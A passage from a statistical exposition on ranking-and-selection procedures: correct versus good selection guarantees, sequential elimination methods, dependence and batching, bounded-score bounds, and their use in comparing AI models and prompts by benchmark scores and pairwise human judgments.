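These rules make sample sizes depend on the first-stage means, which Rinott's proof does not allow. Suppose A is unlucky and averages 30 over its first 20 trials, while B averages 42. The estimated gap is 12, so A gets only 12 more trials. Even if these average 40, A finishes at 33.8. If B's later trials average 35, B finishes at 35.8 and wins. Under Rinott's procedure, A would get 164 more trials and finish at 38.9. A would also win here with Chen and Kelton's cautious gap, but could still lose after a worse start.

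*Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* uses a sequential rule of this kind that Yoon and Bekker published in 2019. The rule recalculates the gaps and variances after every round and stops when no system needs more observations. According to the paper, Yoon and Bekker showed that the rule keeps the PCS guarantee.

The simplest case casts doubt on this. With two systems, a 95% target and a known σ, the rule stops when the observed lead reaches 1.645 standard errors or the sample reaches the size δ requires, whichever comes first. The tester therefore repeats a 95% test after every round without correcting for the repetition, which Nelson warned against. With σ = 20, a true lead of exactly 5 points and 20 first-stage trials, PCS is roughly 94% instead of 95%. A smaller first stage lowers it further.

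The scheduling study used the rule inside simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly compares the current schedule with a slightly changed one and sometimes deliberately accepts a worse schedule. Its authors limited the number of simulations per comparison, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. In preliminary experiments, the limit did not significantly affect the quality of the schedules. They suggest that a wrong pick matters little when two schedules have similar costs, because the search sometimes accepts worse schedules anyway.

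In the study's machine-scheduling problem, using estimated gaps saved fewer simulations than one might expect, and comparisons often used the maximum of 400. The rule was still faster than always running 400 simulations, and the schedules were about as good. Repeated t-tests, which also lack a PCS guarantee, were faster still. The methods that did not give both schedules the same random inputs produced significantly worse schedules. A search can correct a bad comparison later, but a tester who makes a single selection and acts on it cannot.

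### What each saving costs

| Way of saving | Status of the PCS guarantee | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Updating means or variances during sampling | Asymptotic | Assurance at realistic sample sizes |
| BIZ | Proved for normal data with certain known variances | A finite-sample proof when variances are unknown |
| Sphere procedure | Heuristic | Any proof beyond the first drop |
| One test with k hypotheses | Proved for normal data | The certainty that one system is left at the end |
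| Relaxed tolerances | Proved, for checks against a limit | Simplicity, with little gain if means are near the limit |
| Estimated gap in place of δ | No longer covered by Rinott's proof | Protection for a system with an unlucky start |

Tight procedures also leave less room for violations of their assumptions. If KN achieves a PCS of 98.7% when the tester asked for 95%, a mild violation may still leave PCS above the target. If a procedure achieves exactly 95% in the slippage configuration, any violation that lowers PCS there puts it below the target.

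BIZ and the sphere procedure also assume that the systems' scores are independent, so a tester who uses them can't give every configuration the same tasks. If the configurations' scores had a correlation of 0.5 and known variances, KN would need 132 trials on the average path of the running example, fewer than the 202 that BIZ needs with independent scores. For five configurations, a tester may therefore save more trials by pairing the tasks than by avoiding the Bonferroni split. With thousands of systems, the same correlation would roughly halve KN's sample size, a smaller saving than the threefold one that Dieker and Kim measured for procedures without the split.

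## What is guaranteed when the leaders are closer than the margin

If configuration B has a true mean of 38 instead of 35, the five true means are 40, 38, 30, 20 and 20, which lie in the indifference zone. A procedure that guarantees only PCS could then pick even D. Eckman and Henderson point out that the guarantee also does not ensure that sampling ever stops in such cases.

The tester cannot rule out such cases, and they may be common. If there are many systems, the top few are likely to be close together. The same is true if a search algorithm proposed the systems, because these algorithms tend to return similar candidates.

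### The case for good selection

Eckman and Henderson argue that designers of selection procedures should aim for a guarantee on PGS instead. This guarantees that the picked system's true mean is less than δ below the highest with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true means are. In the example above, A and B are good picks, and C, D and E are bad ones. A system exactly δ below the best counts as bad, so a good pick is always the correct pick in the preference zone, and vice versa.

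A PGS guarantee also changes the meaning of δ. If a procedure guarantees only PCS, δ is the smallest lead for which the guarantee applies, although users usually think of it as the smallest difference worth detecting. Consider a tester who would accept any configuration within 5 points of the most harmful one but suspects that A's lead is smaller than that. With only a PCS guarantee, the tester might set δ = 1 to make the guarantee more likely to apply. Bechhofer's formula would then require about 3,730 trials per configuration instead of 150. With a PGS guarantee, the tester can set δ to the 5-point tolerance without having to guess the size of the lead.

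Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection*, add two reasons to accept a system that is nearly the best. A simulation model only approximates reality, so the best system in the model may not be the best in the real world. The user may also have secondary criteria, such as cost.

Parnes and Srinivasan criticized the PCS guarantee in 1986. According to Eckman and Henderson, the two considered it useful only if the user is almost certain beforehand that the means lie in the preference zone, or if the procedure is unlikely to make an unacceptably large error when they do not. Eckman and Henderson see an implicit Bayesian assumption here and suggest that a Bayesian procedure, which starts from explicit prior beliefs about the means, may serve such a user better.

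A PGS guarantee avoids much of this criticism without requiring prior beliefs, because it limits the chance of selecting a system that is worse than the best by δ or more, whatever the true means are. The criticism therefore applies mainly to procedures that guarantee only PCS. Eckman and Henderson still find the PCS guarantee useful, but as a step toward proving PGS.

PGS has a weakness of its own, since it places no limit on how bad the pick can be in the remaining 5% of experiments. A limit on the expected opportunity cost would take the size of the error into account. It would also imply a PGS guarantee, because

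PGS ≥ 1 − (expected opportunity cost)/δ.

Guaranteeing a PGS of 95% this way with δ = 5 requires an expected opportunity cost of at most 0.25 points. That limit is demanding, since a procedure that picked the best system 95% of the time and a system exactly 5 points worse the rest of the time would only just meet it.

### Correct selection without good selection

Any procedure with a PGS guarantee also has the PCS guarantee, because the best system is the only good one in the preference zone. Eckman and Henderson constructed a procedure to show that the converse is false. For the running example, it could work as follows:

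1. Run 384 trials of each configuration, so that the standard error of a difference is 1.44 points.
2. If the highest sample mean leads the second highest by more than 1.3 standard errors, pick the leader.
3. Otherwise, ignore the top two and pick one of the other three at random.

In the preference zone, A leads every rival by at least 5 points, or 3.46 standard errors. As in Bechhofer's proof, there is a 95% chance that sampling error reduces none of these leads by more than 2.16 standard errors. A's observed lead over each rival is then at least 1.3 standard errors, so the procedure picks A.

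Suppose that A and B both have a true mean of 40 and the others have 20. The sample means of A and B are within 1.3 standard errors of each other in about 81% of experiments, and the procedure then picks C, D or E. PGS is therefore about 19%, compared with 40% for picking a configuration at random.

Nobody would use this procedure, which Eckman and Henderson call bizarre, but it shows that a PCS guarantee isn't enough to prove PGS. The proof also has to use something about how the procedure works.

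### When correct selection implies good selection

In 1996, Volker Guiard published a suitable condition on the estimates that the procedure compares at the end, usually the sample means. For any subset of systems, the joint distribution of their estimates must not depend on the true means of the other systems.

The proof pairs each configuration of means in the indifference zone with one in the preference zone. It leaves the best system and all the bad systems where they are, and lowers every other good system to exactly δ below the best. The list 40, 38, 30, 20, 20 becomes 40, 35, 30, 20, 20. The argument then takes four steps:

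1. In the original list, the procedure makes a good pick whenever A's estimate is higher than those of C, D and E, because no bad system can then have the highest estimate.
2. The probability of this event is the same in the lowered list. The event involves only A, C, D and E, whose true means have not changed, so Guiard's condition applies.
3. In the lowered list, this probability is at least the probability that A's estimate is higher than all the others, including B's.
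4. That last probability is the PCS in the lowered list, which is at least 1 − α because the lowered list is in the preference zone.

PGS for the original list is therefore at least 1 − α. Raising A to 43 would also have moved the list into the preference zone, but it would have changed A's lead over C, D and E, so step 2 would have failed.

Bechhofer's procedure satisfies the condition because each sample mean depends only on that system's own trials, and the number of trials is fixed. The same result also follows directly from its confidence intervals. Rinott's procedure satisfies the condition too, because each system's sample size depends only on its own first-stage variance. Changing B's true mean therefore doesn't affect the averages of A, C, D and E.

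The condition can hold even when the estimates are not independent, as in some procedures that give every system the same random inputs. It can also hold when the data are not normal. Eckman and Henderson use it to prove PGS for a 1957 procedure by Milton Sobel and Marilyn Huyett for finding the system with the highest success rate in pass-or-fail trials.

### Why elimination breaks the argument

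In KN, the number of trials a system receives depends on the other systems. If B's true mean rises from 35 to 38, B tends to stay in the experiment longer, which keeps A in longer too, and B may eliminate C sooner. The estimates for A and C therefore depend on B's true mean, and systems eliminated early have no final estimate to compare.

The proof of KN's PCS guarantee considers only the contests that involve A, which is not enough to prove PGS. Suppose the true means are 40 for A, 38 for B, 34 for C, and 20 for the other two systems. C is a bad pick because it is 6 points below A. If B eliminates A by chance, the procedure can still made a good pick by selecting B. But C then has to beat only B, and KN's error bound does not cover that contest because B and C are 4 points apart, which is less than δ. A proof of PGS would have to limit the probability of such chains of eliminations.

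Anthony Hayter proposed a condition in 1994 that seemed better suited to these procedures. It requires that raising one system's true mean never makes another system more likely to be picked. If this holds, lowering B from 38 to 35 in the list 40, 38, 30, 20, 20 makes no other system less likely to be picked, so the chance of picking C, D or E does not fall. The new list is in the preference zone, where that chance is at most 5%, so it was also at most 5% in the original list. If several good systems trail the best, we can lower them one at a time and repeat the argument.

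It seems obvious that a system cannot benefit from a stronger competitor. Hayter showed that it can, using a simple procedure for three systems:

1. Take a first sample from each system.
2. Drop the system with the lowest sample mean.
3. Take many more observations from the other two, and pick the one with the higher overall mean.

Making C stronger can raise B's chance of winning. Suppose A and B have true means of 40 and 35, σ is 20, and the first sample consists of 20 trials of each system. If the second sample is very large, the procedure almost always picks the better of the two survivors, so B can win only if A has the lowest first-stage mean and drops out. This happens in fewer than 0.1% of experiments when C's true mean is 20. When C's true mean is 34, it happens in about 8% of experiments, and B then beats C.

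Eckman and Henderson suspect that NSGS, the two-stage procedure with a screen, could behave similarly if the user allots most of the error probability to the screen. They also offer a weaker condition that is still sufficient for PGS, namely that raising a system's true mean does not make the procedure more likely to pick a worse system. Hayter's example does not violate this condition, since B is better than C, but the condition is also hard to verify for a real procedure.

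### The status of KN's good-selection guarantee

Kim and Nelson's 2001 paper claimed to prove that KN guarantees PGS. Eckman and Henderson report that this proof is incorrect, as is the proof for a related procedure that Juta Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong published in 2006. In 2018, Eckman and Henderson listed it as an open question whether KN and Paulson's procedure guarantee PGS, and no valid proof seems to have appeared since. BIZ also lacked a valid proof that it guarantees PGS.

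KN's PCS guarantee is unaffected. But no proven guarantee supports the conclusion that its pick in the inventory example was within $1,000 of the best.

In published experiments, KN has made good picks even in the indifference zone. Fan and colleagues simulated 495 ways of stationing four ambulances among nine bases to reach as many emergency calls as possible within eight minutes. The best plan reached 81.89% of calls in time and the next best reached 81.62%, a gap smaller than the margin of one percentage point. A version of KN called KN++, which updates its variance estimates during sampling, picked the best plan in 93% of runs and one of the next three plans, all within the margin, in the rest. These results suggest that frequent failures are unlikely, but experiments, unlike a proof, cannot cover every configuration of means.

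Other researchers have obtained PGS guarantees by changing the elimination rule. Two papers from the early 1980s widened the triangles in procedures like Paulson's, but Eckman and Henderson consider the resulting procedures excessively conservative. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) proves good selection for a later elimination procedure by requiring the best system to eliminate every bad system and survive contests with the other good ones. This rules out the chain in which B eliminates A and then loses to C. The requirement is strict because, in a two-system contest under KN, a rival with the same true mean as A would eliminate A half the time.

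Another procedure, by Soonhui Lee and Nelson, resamples the data already collected to estimate the probability of a good selection, and stops sampling when the estimate is high enough. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, and it needs the same number of observations from every system. *General-Purpose Ranking and Selection for Stochastic Simulation with Streaming Input Data* (Gonzalez-Hodar and Song, 2025) extends the method to simulations whose inputs become more precise as new real-world data arrive.

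### The envelope procedure

Ma and Henderson (2017), in *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection*, avoid the problem by never eliminating a system. Their envelope procedure assumes independent, normal observations with known variances. After n observations, each system has the interval

sample mean ± ησ/√n.

The constant η is large enough that the limits hold throughout the experiment, however often the tester checks them. For five systems and α = 0.05, η is about 3.5, so the interval after 100 trials in the running example is the sample mean plus or minus 7 points. The tester keeps sampling until the leader's lower limit is no more than δ below the highest upper limit among the other systems, then picks the leader.

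The proof needs only one limit for each system. With probability at least 1 − α, the best system's upper limit never falls below its true mean, and no other system's lower limit ever rises above its own true mean. Suppose this holds and the tester picks B although A is the best. Then

B's true mean ≥ B's lower limit ≥ A's upper limit − δ ≥ A's true mean − δ.

So B is within δ of A. This argument holds however the tester divides the trials among the systems, so Ma and Henderson concentrate them on the leader and its closest challengers. They choose each batch of trials to narrow the gap between the two limits in the stopping rule as much as possible.

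In the running example, with true means of 40, 35, 30, 20 and 20, the envelope procedure could stop on the average path after 467 trials: 196 each of A and B, 49 of C, and 13 each of D and E. KN with σ known would take 260 trials and Bechhofer's procedure 750. If B tied with A at 40, the envelope procedure would need 784 trials each of A and B, and about 1,620 in total. Bechhofer's procedure would guarantee a PGS of 95% with the same 750 trials.

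The envelope procedure does better when there are many systems with widely spread means. Ma and Henderson compared it with KN and BIZ, adapting KN to known variances. The table gives average total observations for 10,000 systems with a 95% target:

| True means | KN | BIZ | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippage configuration | 50.2 million | 25.5 million | 38.5 million |
| Evenly spaced, δ apart | 69,400 | 38,400 | 37,900 |
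| Random, standard deviation 2δ | 8.2 million | 5.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Random, standard deviation 5δ | 3.5 million | 2.2 million | 0.5 million |

With 100 systems in the slippage configuration, Ma and Henderson's procedure took about 10% more observations than KN. Its measured probability of good selection (PGS) was 100% in every test, well above the 95% target, so they think it could use fewer observations. In the tests with random means, where the best system often led by less than δ, KN and BIZ also made good selections at least 99.8% of the time.

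### Selecting without a margin

Fan and colleagues' procedure also compares systems in pairs, but replaces KN's closing triangle with a boundary that keeps widening. For each pair, let t be the number of rounds divided by the estimated variance of the paired differences. The tester multiplies the difference in sample means by t and drops the lower system when the size of the result reaches

√( [c + ln(t + 1)] (t + 1) ), with c = −2 ln( 2α/(k − 1) ).

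This boundary grows faster than the noise but more slowly than a real difference in means, which is proportional to t after the multiplication. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the noise grows no faster than about √(t ln ln t).

This formula for c gives an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes accurate as α approaches zero. For normal data, Fan and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee for a version in which the tester finds c numerically.

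If systems tie exactly for the best, sampling can continue forever. A tie among weaker systems can cause this only if the procedure has already eliminated the best one, which happens with probability at most α. The tester can stop at any time and report the remaining systems, which include the best with probability at least 1 − α. *An Integrated Formulation for Multinomial Selection* allows a similar result in a related problem, finding the most likely of several categories. Its procedure must name the best category in the preference zone, but in the indifference zone it may instead return a subset that contains the best.

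To ensure that sampling ends, Fan and colleagues add an error tolerance that serves as δ. Sampling stops when the average path for a difference of exactly δ would have reached the boundary, and the tester picks the survivor with the highest sample mean. They prove that this version guarantees PGS asymptotically.

The tolerance δ has little effect on the sample size when the means are well separated, because most contests end before the limit. In a test with 50 systems and evenly spaced means, reducing δ to a fifth of the true lead raised the average total from 3,119 to 3,615 observations. The same reduction raised the total for KN++ from 2,002 to 12,540.

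Fan and colleagues also compared the version without a tolerance with KN++ for several choices of δ. The means were evenly spaced and the target PCS was 95%. The table gives average total observations, with PCS in brackets where it was below 99%:

| Procedure | 20 systems | 500 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-free | 2,816 | 9,138 |
| KN++, δ four times the true lead | 264 (70%) | 5,164 (79%) |
| KN++, δ twice the true lead | 550 (91%) | 5,721 (97%) |
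| KN++, δ equal to the true lead | 1,371 | 7,217 |
| KN++, δ half the true lead | 3,247 | 10,770 |
| KN++, δ one-eighth of the true lead | 14,700 | 36,280 |

A user who knew the true lead would do better with KN++, but the advantage shrinks as the number of systems grows. With 500 systems, most comparisons are between systems that differ by much more than δ, and the margin-free boundary is more efficient for these.

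Fan and colleagues chose the ambulance example because they think no difference is too small to matter when lives are at stake. With a margin of one percentage point, KN++ needed 7,943 observations and the margin-free procedure with the same tolerance needed 18,590. With a margin of 0.1 points, KN++ needed 110,700 and the margin-free procedure needed 21,020. In both cases, the margin-free procedure picked the best plan in all 1,000 runs.

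In the running example, which has only five configurations, the margin-free procedure would take about 1,680 trials on the average path. KN takes 318 with δ = 5 and would take about 2,010 with δ = 1. The margin-free procedure's total also depends on the units of measurement, because the boundary adds 1 to t. If the grader scored harm from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the total would fall to about 1,200. KN's sample sizes do not depend on the units.

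### The same goal in bandit research

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "multi-armed bandits". They call a PGS guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC) selection, meaning that the selected system is within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α. PAC selection is a standard goal in this field, and the indifference zone rarely appears. Researchers usually assume that observations are bounded or have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with known variance. In the bounded case, the resulting sample sizes are valid even if the data are not normal.

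*An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2023) uses ε for the margin and δ for the error probability. Its algorithm repeatedly samples either the current leader or the most serious challenger. It stops when the leader's observed lead over each rival, plus the margin, is large enough compared with the uncertainty in that lead. As in the envelope procedure, the PAC guarantee holds for any sampling rule.

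Bandit researchers have also proved lower bounds on the number of observations that any PAC procedure needs. These bounds help answer a question that Eckman and Henderson left open, which is whether indifference-zone procedures are slow to separate close leaders because of a flaw or because guaranteeing PGS makes this unavoidable. For two systems with normal data and equal, known variances, the bound that Jourdan and colleagues use is proportional to 1/(true gap + margin)² when the error probability is very small, so it is four times as high when the systems are exactly tied as when the leader is ahead by exactly the margin.

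When two systems are tied, either is a good pick, but the tester still has to rule out that the picked system is worse than the other by the full margin. When the better system leads by the margin, the true difference is twice as far from that possibility as it is in a tie, so a quarter of the observations can be enough. Any procedure that guarantees PGS therefore needs some of the extra sampling among close leaders.

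## When observations are not independent and normal

The proofs of the guarantees so far assume that each system's scores are independent draws from a single normal distribution. Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures also require independence between systems, while KN allows dependence between them as long as the paired differences are normal. Rinott's procedure and KN both need the sample variance to be independent of the sample mean, which is true only of normal data.

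Non-normal scores often do little harm, because the average of 150 scores is close to normal even when single scores are not. Dependence between the trials of one system is more dangerous. Suppose that half of the variance of 400 in the running example comes from differences between tasks, and half from chance variation between repeated runs of the same task. The tester runs 15 tasks ten times each and gives every configuration its own set of tasks. Each configuration then has the 150 trials that Bechhofer's formula requires, but the variance of its sample mean is

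200/15 + 200/150 = 14.7,

instead of 400/150 = 2.7. PCS in the slippage configuration drops from 95% to about 59%. Running each task a thousand times would barely help, because the term 200/15 stays. The sample variance gives no warning either, since it still comes out close to 400.

### Batching

Simulation researchers have dealt with dependence for decades. Kim and Nelson distinguish simulations that have a natural end from those that don't. A model of a shop that opens at 6 a.m. ends when the shop closes at night, so the user can simulate many separate days and treat each day's average waiting time as one observation. These averages are independent and roughly normal. A model of a factory that runs around the clock has no natural end, and the user often simulates one long run. Waiting times within that run are correlated, because a long delay for one job tends to delay the next.

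The usual remedy is batching. The user divides a long run into batches of consecutive outputs and treats the average of each batch as one observation. These averages are closer to normal than the raw outputs. They are also less dependent, because only outputs near the border between two batches are strongly related. Batches of several thousand outputs are common.

Batching can make a sequential procedure use many more trials, since it can't drop a system in the middle of a batch. Suppose the tester in the running example uses KN with averages of ten trials as the basic observations and takes ten batches in the first stage. Every configuration then needs 100 trials before the first check. On the average path, C, D and E leave at that check and B leaves after 130 trials, for a total of 560. KN needed 318 trials with single scores, and 340 when the tester checked after every ten. Batching needs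 more than either because each first-stage observation now takes ten trials, so clearly inferior systems stay in for much longer. Kim and Nelson therefore prefer procedures that work on the raw outputs, even though nobody can prove a finite-sample guarantee for them.

### Asymptotic validity

Such procedures come with a guarantee in the limit as δ and all the true gaps shrink together, in fixed proportion. Shrinking only one of them would not give a useful limit. If δ shrinks while the true gaps stay the same, the sample size grows and PCS approaches 1 for any sensible procedure. If the gaps shrink while δ stays the same, the means end up in the indifference zone.

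In the running example, dividing the margin and the gaps by ten gives a margin of 0.5 and gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. Bechhofer's formula now requires about 15,000 trials per configuration instead of 150. A's lead over B is one-tenth as large, but so is the standard error, so the lead is still 2.16 standard errors and A is no easier to pick out. Each average now contains a hundred times as many scores, so the shape of their distribution matters less. A procedure is asymptotically valid if its PCS tends to at least 1 − α as the margin and gaps keep shrinking in this way. Kim and Nelson describe the limit as what happens when the problem gets harder, which is the relevant case because procedures make few errors on easy problems.

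Elimination procedures use the data after every round, so the whole path of running sums has to approach Brownian motion. The ordinary central limit theorem covers only the average at one fixed sample size, so these procedures need a functional central limit theorem, which gives conditions for the whole path to converge. *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations* (Glynn and Whitt, 1992) showed that such a theorem, together with a variance estimate that converges to the true value, is enough to make a related procedure asymptotically valid, in which sampling continues until a confidence region is small enough.

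Kim and Nelson (2006), in *On the Asymptotic Validity of Fully Sequential Selection Procedures for Steady-State Simulation*, proved asymptotic validity for selection procedures that use one long run per system, including KN++, which updates its variance estimates during sampling. Their result allows correlated outputs because it uses the limit of n times the variance of the mean of n outputs, which includes the effect of the correlations. An ordinary sample variance omits that effect, so the user needs a more elaborate estimator. The original proof requires the systems to be independent. Malone, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Performance of Variance Updating Ranking and Selection Procedures*, modified KN++ so that the result also holds with common random numbers.

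Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier proved the same kind of asymptotic guarantee for BIZ with known variances and non-normal data. They also showed that the limit is exactly 1 − α for the hardest configurations of means, so BIZ avoids the Bonferroni waste in this setting too.

None of these results establishes how small δ must be before PCS is close to its limit. For a tester with fixed values such as δ = 5 and σ = 20, PCS could therefore be above or below 95%. The theorem by Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier also fixes the proportions between the gaps before letting δ shrink, so it does not give a single δ that is small enough for every configuration of means.

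Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier ran BIZ 10,000 times at each of several margins on 100 systems in the slippage configuration, with a target PCS of 90%. In a typical case, PCS stayed above 90% at every margin. To show BIZ's weakness, they then made the best system's variance 100 times that of the others, with known variances and no first stage. Although the data were normal, PCS fell significantly below 90% at large margins and returned to 90% only as δ shrank. A large margin lets BIZ stop after very few observations, when the best system's average is still erratic. When variances are unknown, Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier recommend a first stage of 100 observations.

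KN++ came closer to its target in the tests by Malone and colleagues. They used normal data, a 95% target and a margin of about a third of the best system's standard deviation, close to the quarter in the running example. The lowest PCS they observed was 93.8%. In one case with 25 systems in the slippage configuration, KN++ took 5,906 observations on average and KN took 11,014. KN++ therefore saved almost half of the observations, but the tester gives up a proof that the guarantee holds at the actual sample size.

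### Assuming only that scores are bounded

A tester who wants a finite-sample guarantee without normality can use the fact that harm scores have a lowest and a highest possible value. Rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that for n independent scores in this range,

P(sample mean exceeds true mean by at least t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

and the same bound holds for falling short by t. It holds for every distribution on the range.

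Eckman and Henderson use it to explain a simple procedure from bandit research, which takes n observations of each system and picks the highest sample mean. As before, a bad system is one whose true mean is at least δ below the best.

1. A bad system can beat the best only if its own sample mean is at least δ/2 too high or the best system's is at least δ/2 too low. Otherwise the two errors together are smaller than the gap.
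2. By Hoeffding's inequality with t = δ/2, each of these events has probability at most exp(−nδ²/2), so the bad system wins with probability at most 2 exp(−nδ²/2).
3. Setting this bound equal to α/k and solving for n gives

n = (2/δ²) ln(2k/α).

4. There are at most k − 1 bad systems, so the chance that any of them beats the best is at most (k − 1)α/k, which is less than α.

The procedure therefore guarantees PGS, whatever the true means are. In the running example, δ is 0.05 on the new scale, and the formula gives 800 × ln(200) = 4,238.7. The tester needs 4,239 trials of each configuration, or 21,195 in total. Bechhofer's procedure needs 150 of each, or 750 in total.

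Most of the increase does not come from giving up normality as such. Adding one change at a time shows where it comes from:

| What the tester assumes or does | Trials per configuration |
|---|---|
| Normal scores, known σ of 20 points | 150 |
| Normal scores, largest possible σ of 50 points | 934 |
| Bounded scores, Hoeffding's inequality applied to each difference | 1,753 |
| Bounded scores, margin split in half as above | 4,239 |

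The first step increases the number of trials by the largest factor, about six. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for scores that are always 0 or 100, even if the real ones mostly lie in the middle. The third row applies the same inequality to the difference between two sample means, which gives n = ln((k − 1)/α)/δ². That version requires the systems to be independent of one another, whereas splitting the margin also works when they are not, such as when a tester gives every configuration the same tasks.

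Pass/fail scores, with 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, do not fit the normal theory, because their mean determines their variance. At a harm rate of p the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.01 at p = 1%. The sample mean and the sample variance are therefore not independent, and the difficulty of a slippage configuration depends on the level of the harm rates as well as on the gaps. Low rates can also cause problems for a procedure that estimates variances. If two configurations both have a harm rate of 1%, ten trials of each contain no harmful response in 82% of experiments. The estimated variance is then zero, and KN++ would stop at once. Malone and colleagues avoid this by taking ten more trials at a time until the estimate is positive. They tested the procedure on three systems with success rates of 85%, 79% and 79%, and a PCS target of 95%.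 PCS was 94.9% when the correlation between systems was 0.05, but only 91.3% when it was 0.5.

### What counts as one observation in an AI test

Hoeffding's inequality removes the need for normal scores but still requires independent ones. In a test of AI models, whether the scores are independent depends on what the tester counts as one observation. It could be a repeated run of the same question, a new question, a new wording of the prompt, or a whole subject area. The choice determines both the variance in the sample-size formula and the population that the guarantee covers:

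| Unit | Variation that counts as noise | What the true mean describes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | The model's own randomness | These questions, in these wordings |
| Question | Differences between questions | Further questions of the same kind |
| Prompt wording | Differences between wordings | These questions in further wordings |
| Subject area | Differences between areas | Further areas like those tested |

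A small variance can therefore mean that the guarantee covers very little. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on each of three small open-weight models. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, so repeating a question should give practically the same answer. If each repeated run counted as one observation, the variance would be close to zero and a few runs would seem enough to identify the best prompt.

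But the winning prompt changed when Du and colleagues drew different questions. They drew five samples of 200 questions each from a benchmark of school mathematics problems. For a model called Phi, the rankings of the 20 prompts were very similar across samples, with an average correlation of 0.91, but three different prompts came first. On a broader knowledge test, five samples of the same size produced five different winners for a model called Mistral. They found that the clearly weak prompts were easy to identify and that the instability was mainly among prompts with similar scores. A tester with a PGS guarantee and a suitable margin doesn't need to worry about these changes, because any of the close leaders would be a good pick.

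### Neuhof and Benjamini's comparison of units

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analyzed one set of test results with several units. The results cover 15 language models, each tested with 100 prompt variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini sampled 100 questions from each subject, so each model has 570,000 scores, each either right or wrong.

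They calculated a confidence interval for each model's rank by testing, for every pair of models, whether one was better than the other. The tests used paired differences in scores and a correction for multiple tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is 15 minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, a model that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than ten has an interval from third to fifth.

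The average difference between two models is the same whatever the unit is. Only its estimated standard error and the number of units change:

| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| Prompt variant | 100 | Almost the same picture |
| Subject | 57 | Intervals overlap; three models could be fourth from the top |

The models' relative performance varies more from subject to subject than from wording to wording, so the subject intervals would be wider even if there were as few prompts as subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini checked this by repeating the prompt analysis with 57 randomly chosen variants, and the results stayed the same.

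They warn that treating all 570,000 scores as independent generally understates the uncertainty, because scores for the same subject, question or prompt are related. The resulting intervals apply only to this set of questions and prompts. Using subjects as the unit extends the conclusions to new subjects, provided the 57 are like a random sample of the subjects the user cares about.

Within a single subject, Neuhof and Benjamini compared 100 questions with 100 prompts, and the questions again produced more variation. Some subjects hardly separated the models. In virology, nearly all 15 models were statistically equivalent, and Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative in this sense. They suggest dropping such subjects from the comparison and setting aside part of the error probability to account for choosing which ones to drop. This improves the contrast between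 models but restricts the population to subjects on which models differ.

They also repeated the analysis with an indifference margin of 2 percentage points, treating smaller differences in accuracy as unimportant. The rank intervals then overlapped for every unit, even with single scores. The margin made their result less decisive because they required evidence that one model was better by more than 2 points. Many of the differences among the middle-ranked models were statistically clear but too small to pass this stricter test. In Bechhofer's procedure, a larger margin makes the task easier, because the tester only has to avoid picking a system that is worse than the best by the margin or more.

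### Planning with subject areas as the unit

The same issue affects the sample size in the running example. Suppose the difference between any two models varies between subject areas with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the tester wants the guarantee to cover new areas. Bechhofer's procedure requires the standard error of a difference to be at most δ/h = 5/2.160 = 2.31 points. With ten areas, the variation between areas alone contributes 8/√10 = 2.53 points, so no number of trials in those areas is enough.

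The tester needs at least 12 areas, and more of them save trials. With m areas and n trials of each configuration spread evenly over them, the variance of a difference is

64/m + 800/n,

and it must not exceed 2.31², or about 5.36. With 15 areas, the tester needs about 730 trials of each configuration. With 30 areas, about 250 are enough. Adding areas reduces both terms if it also adds trials, while adding trials to the same areas reduces only the second.

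If the tester cares only about the original ten areas, the variation between them is part of the true means rather than noise. Then 150 trials with fresh tasks would be enough, as long as σ = 20 describes the variation within areas. But the configuration that is most harmful on average over those ten areas may not be the most harmful over all the areas in which people will use the model. More trials cannot correct for a poor choice of areas or a consistently biased grader.

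### Ranking models by pairwise human judgments

Some qualities are hard to score from 0 to 100, so evaluators show people two models' responses to a prompt and ask which is better. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential procedure for such data that does not assume normal scores or a fixed number of judgments.

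To compare models A and B, the procedure keeps a measure of evidence for each, starting at 1. In the simplest version, each judgment for A multiplies A's evidence by 2ν and each judgment for B multiplies it by 2(1 − ν), where ν is a number between ½ and 1 that the procedure sets from earlier judgments. For B's evidence, the two multipliers are swapped. The procedure stops when either model's evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, and names that model the winner.

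The procedure is "anytime-valid", meaning that the tester can check the results after every judgment and the error guarantee still holds. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the chance of stopping and naming the worse model is at most α unless the two models are exactly tied. This follows from applying the gambler argument behind Wang, Wan and Chen's test with k hypotheses to the evidence for the worse model. The proof requires that people's chance of preferring A on a given prompt stays the same throughout and does not depend on earlier judgments.

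The procedure has no margin, and it needs many judgments when the contest is close. Suppose people prefer A in 60% of comparisons and ν is 0.6. Each judgment for A multiplies its evidence by 1.2 and each judgment for B multiplies it by 0.8, so A's evidence reaches 20 after about 149 judgments on the average path. If people prefer A in only 51% of comparisons, A needs about 15,000 judgments even with the best choice of ν.

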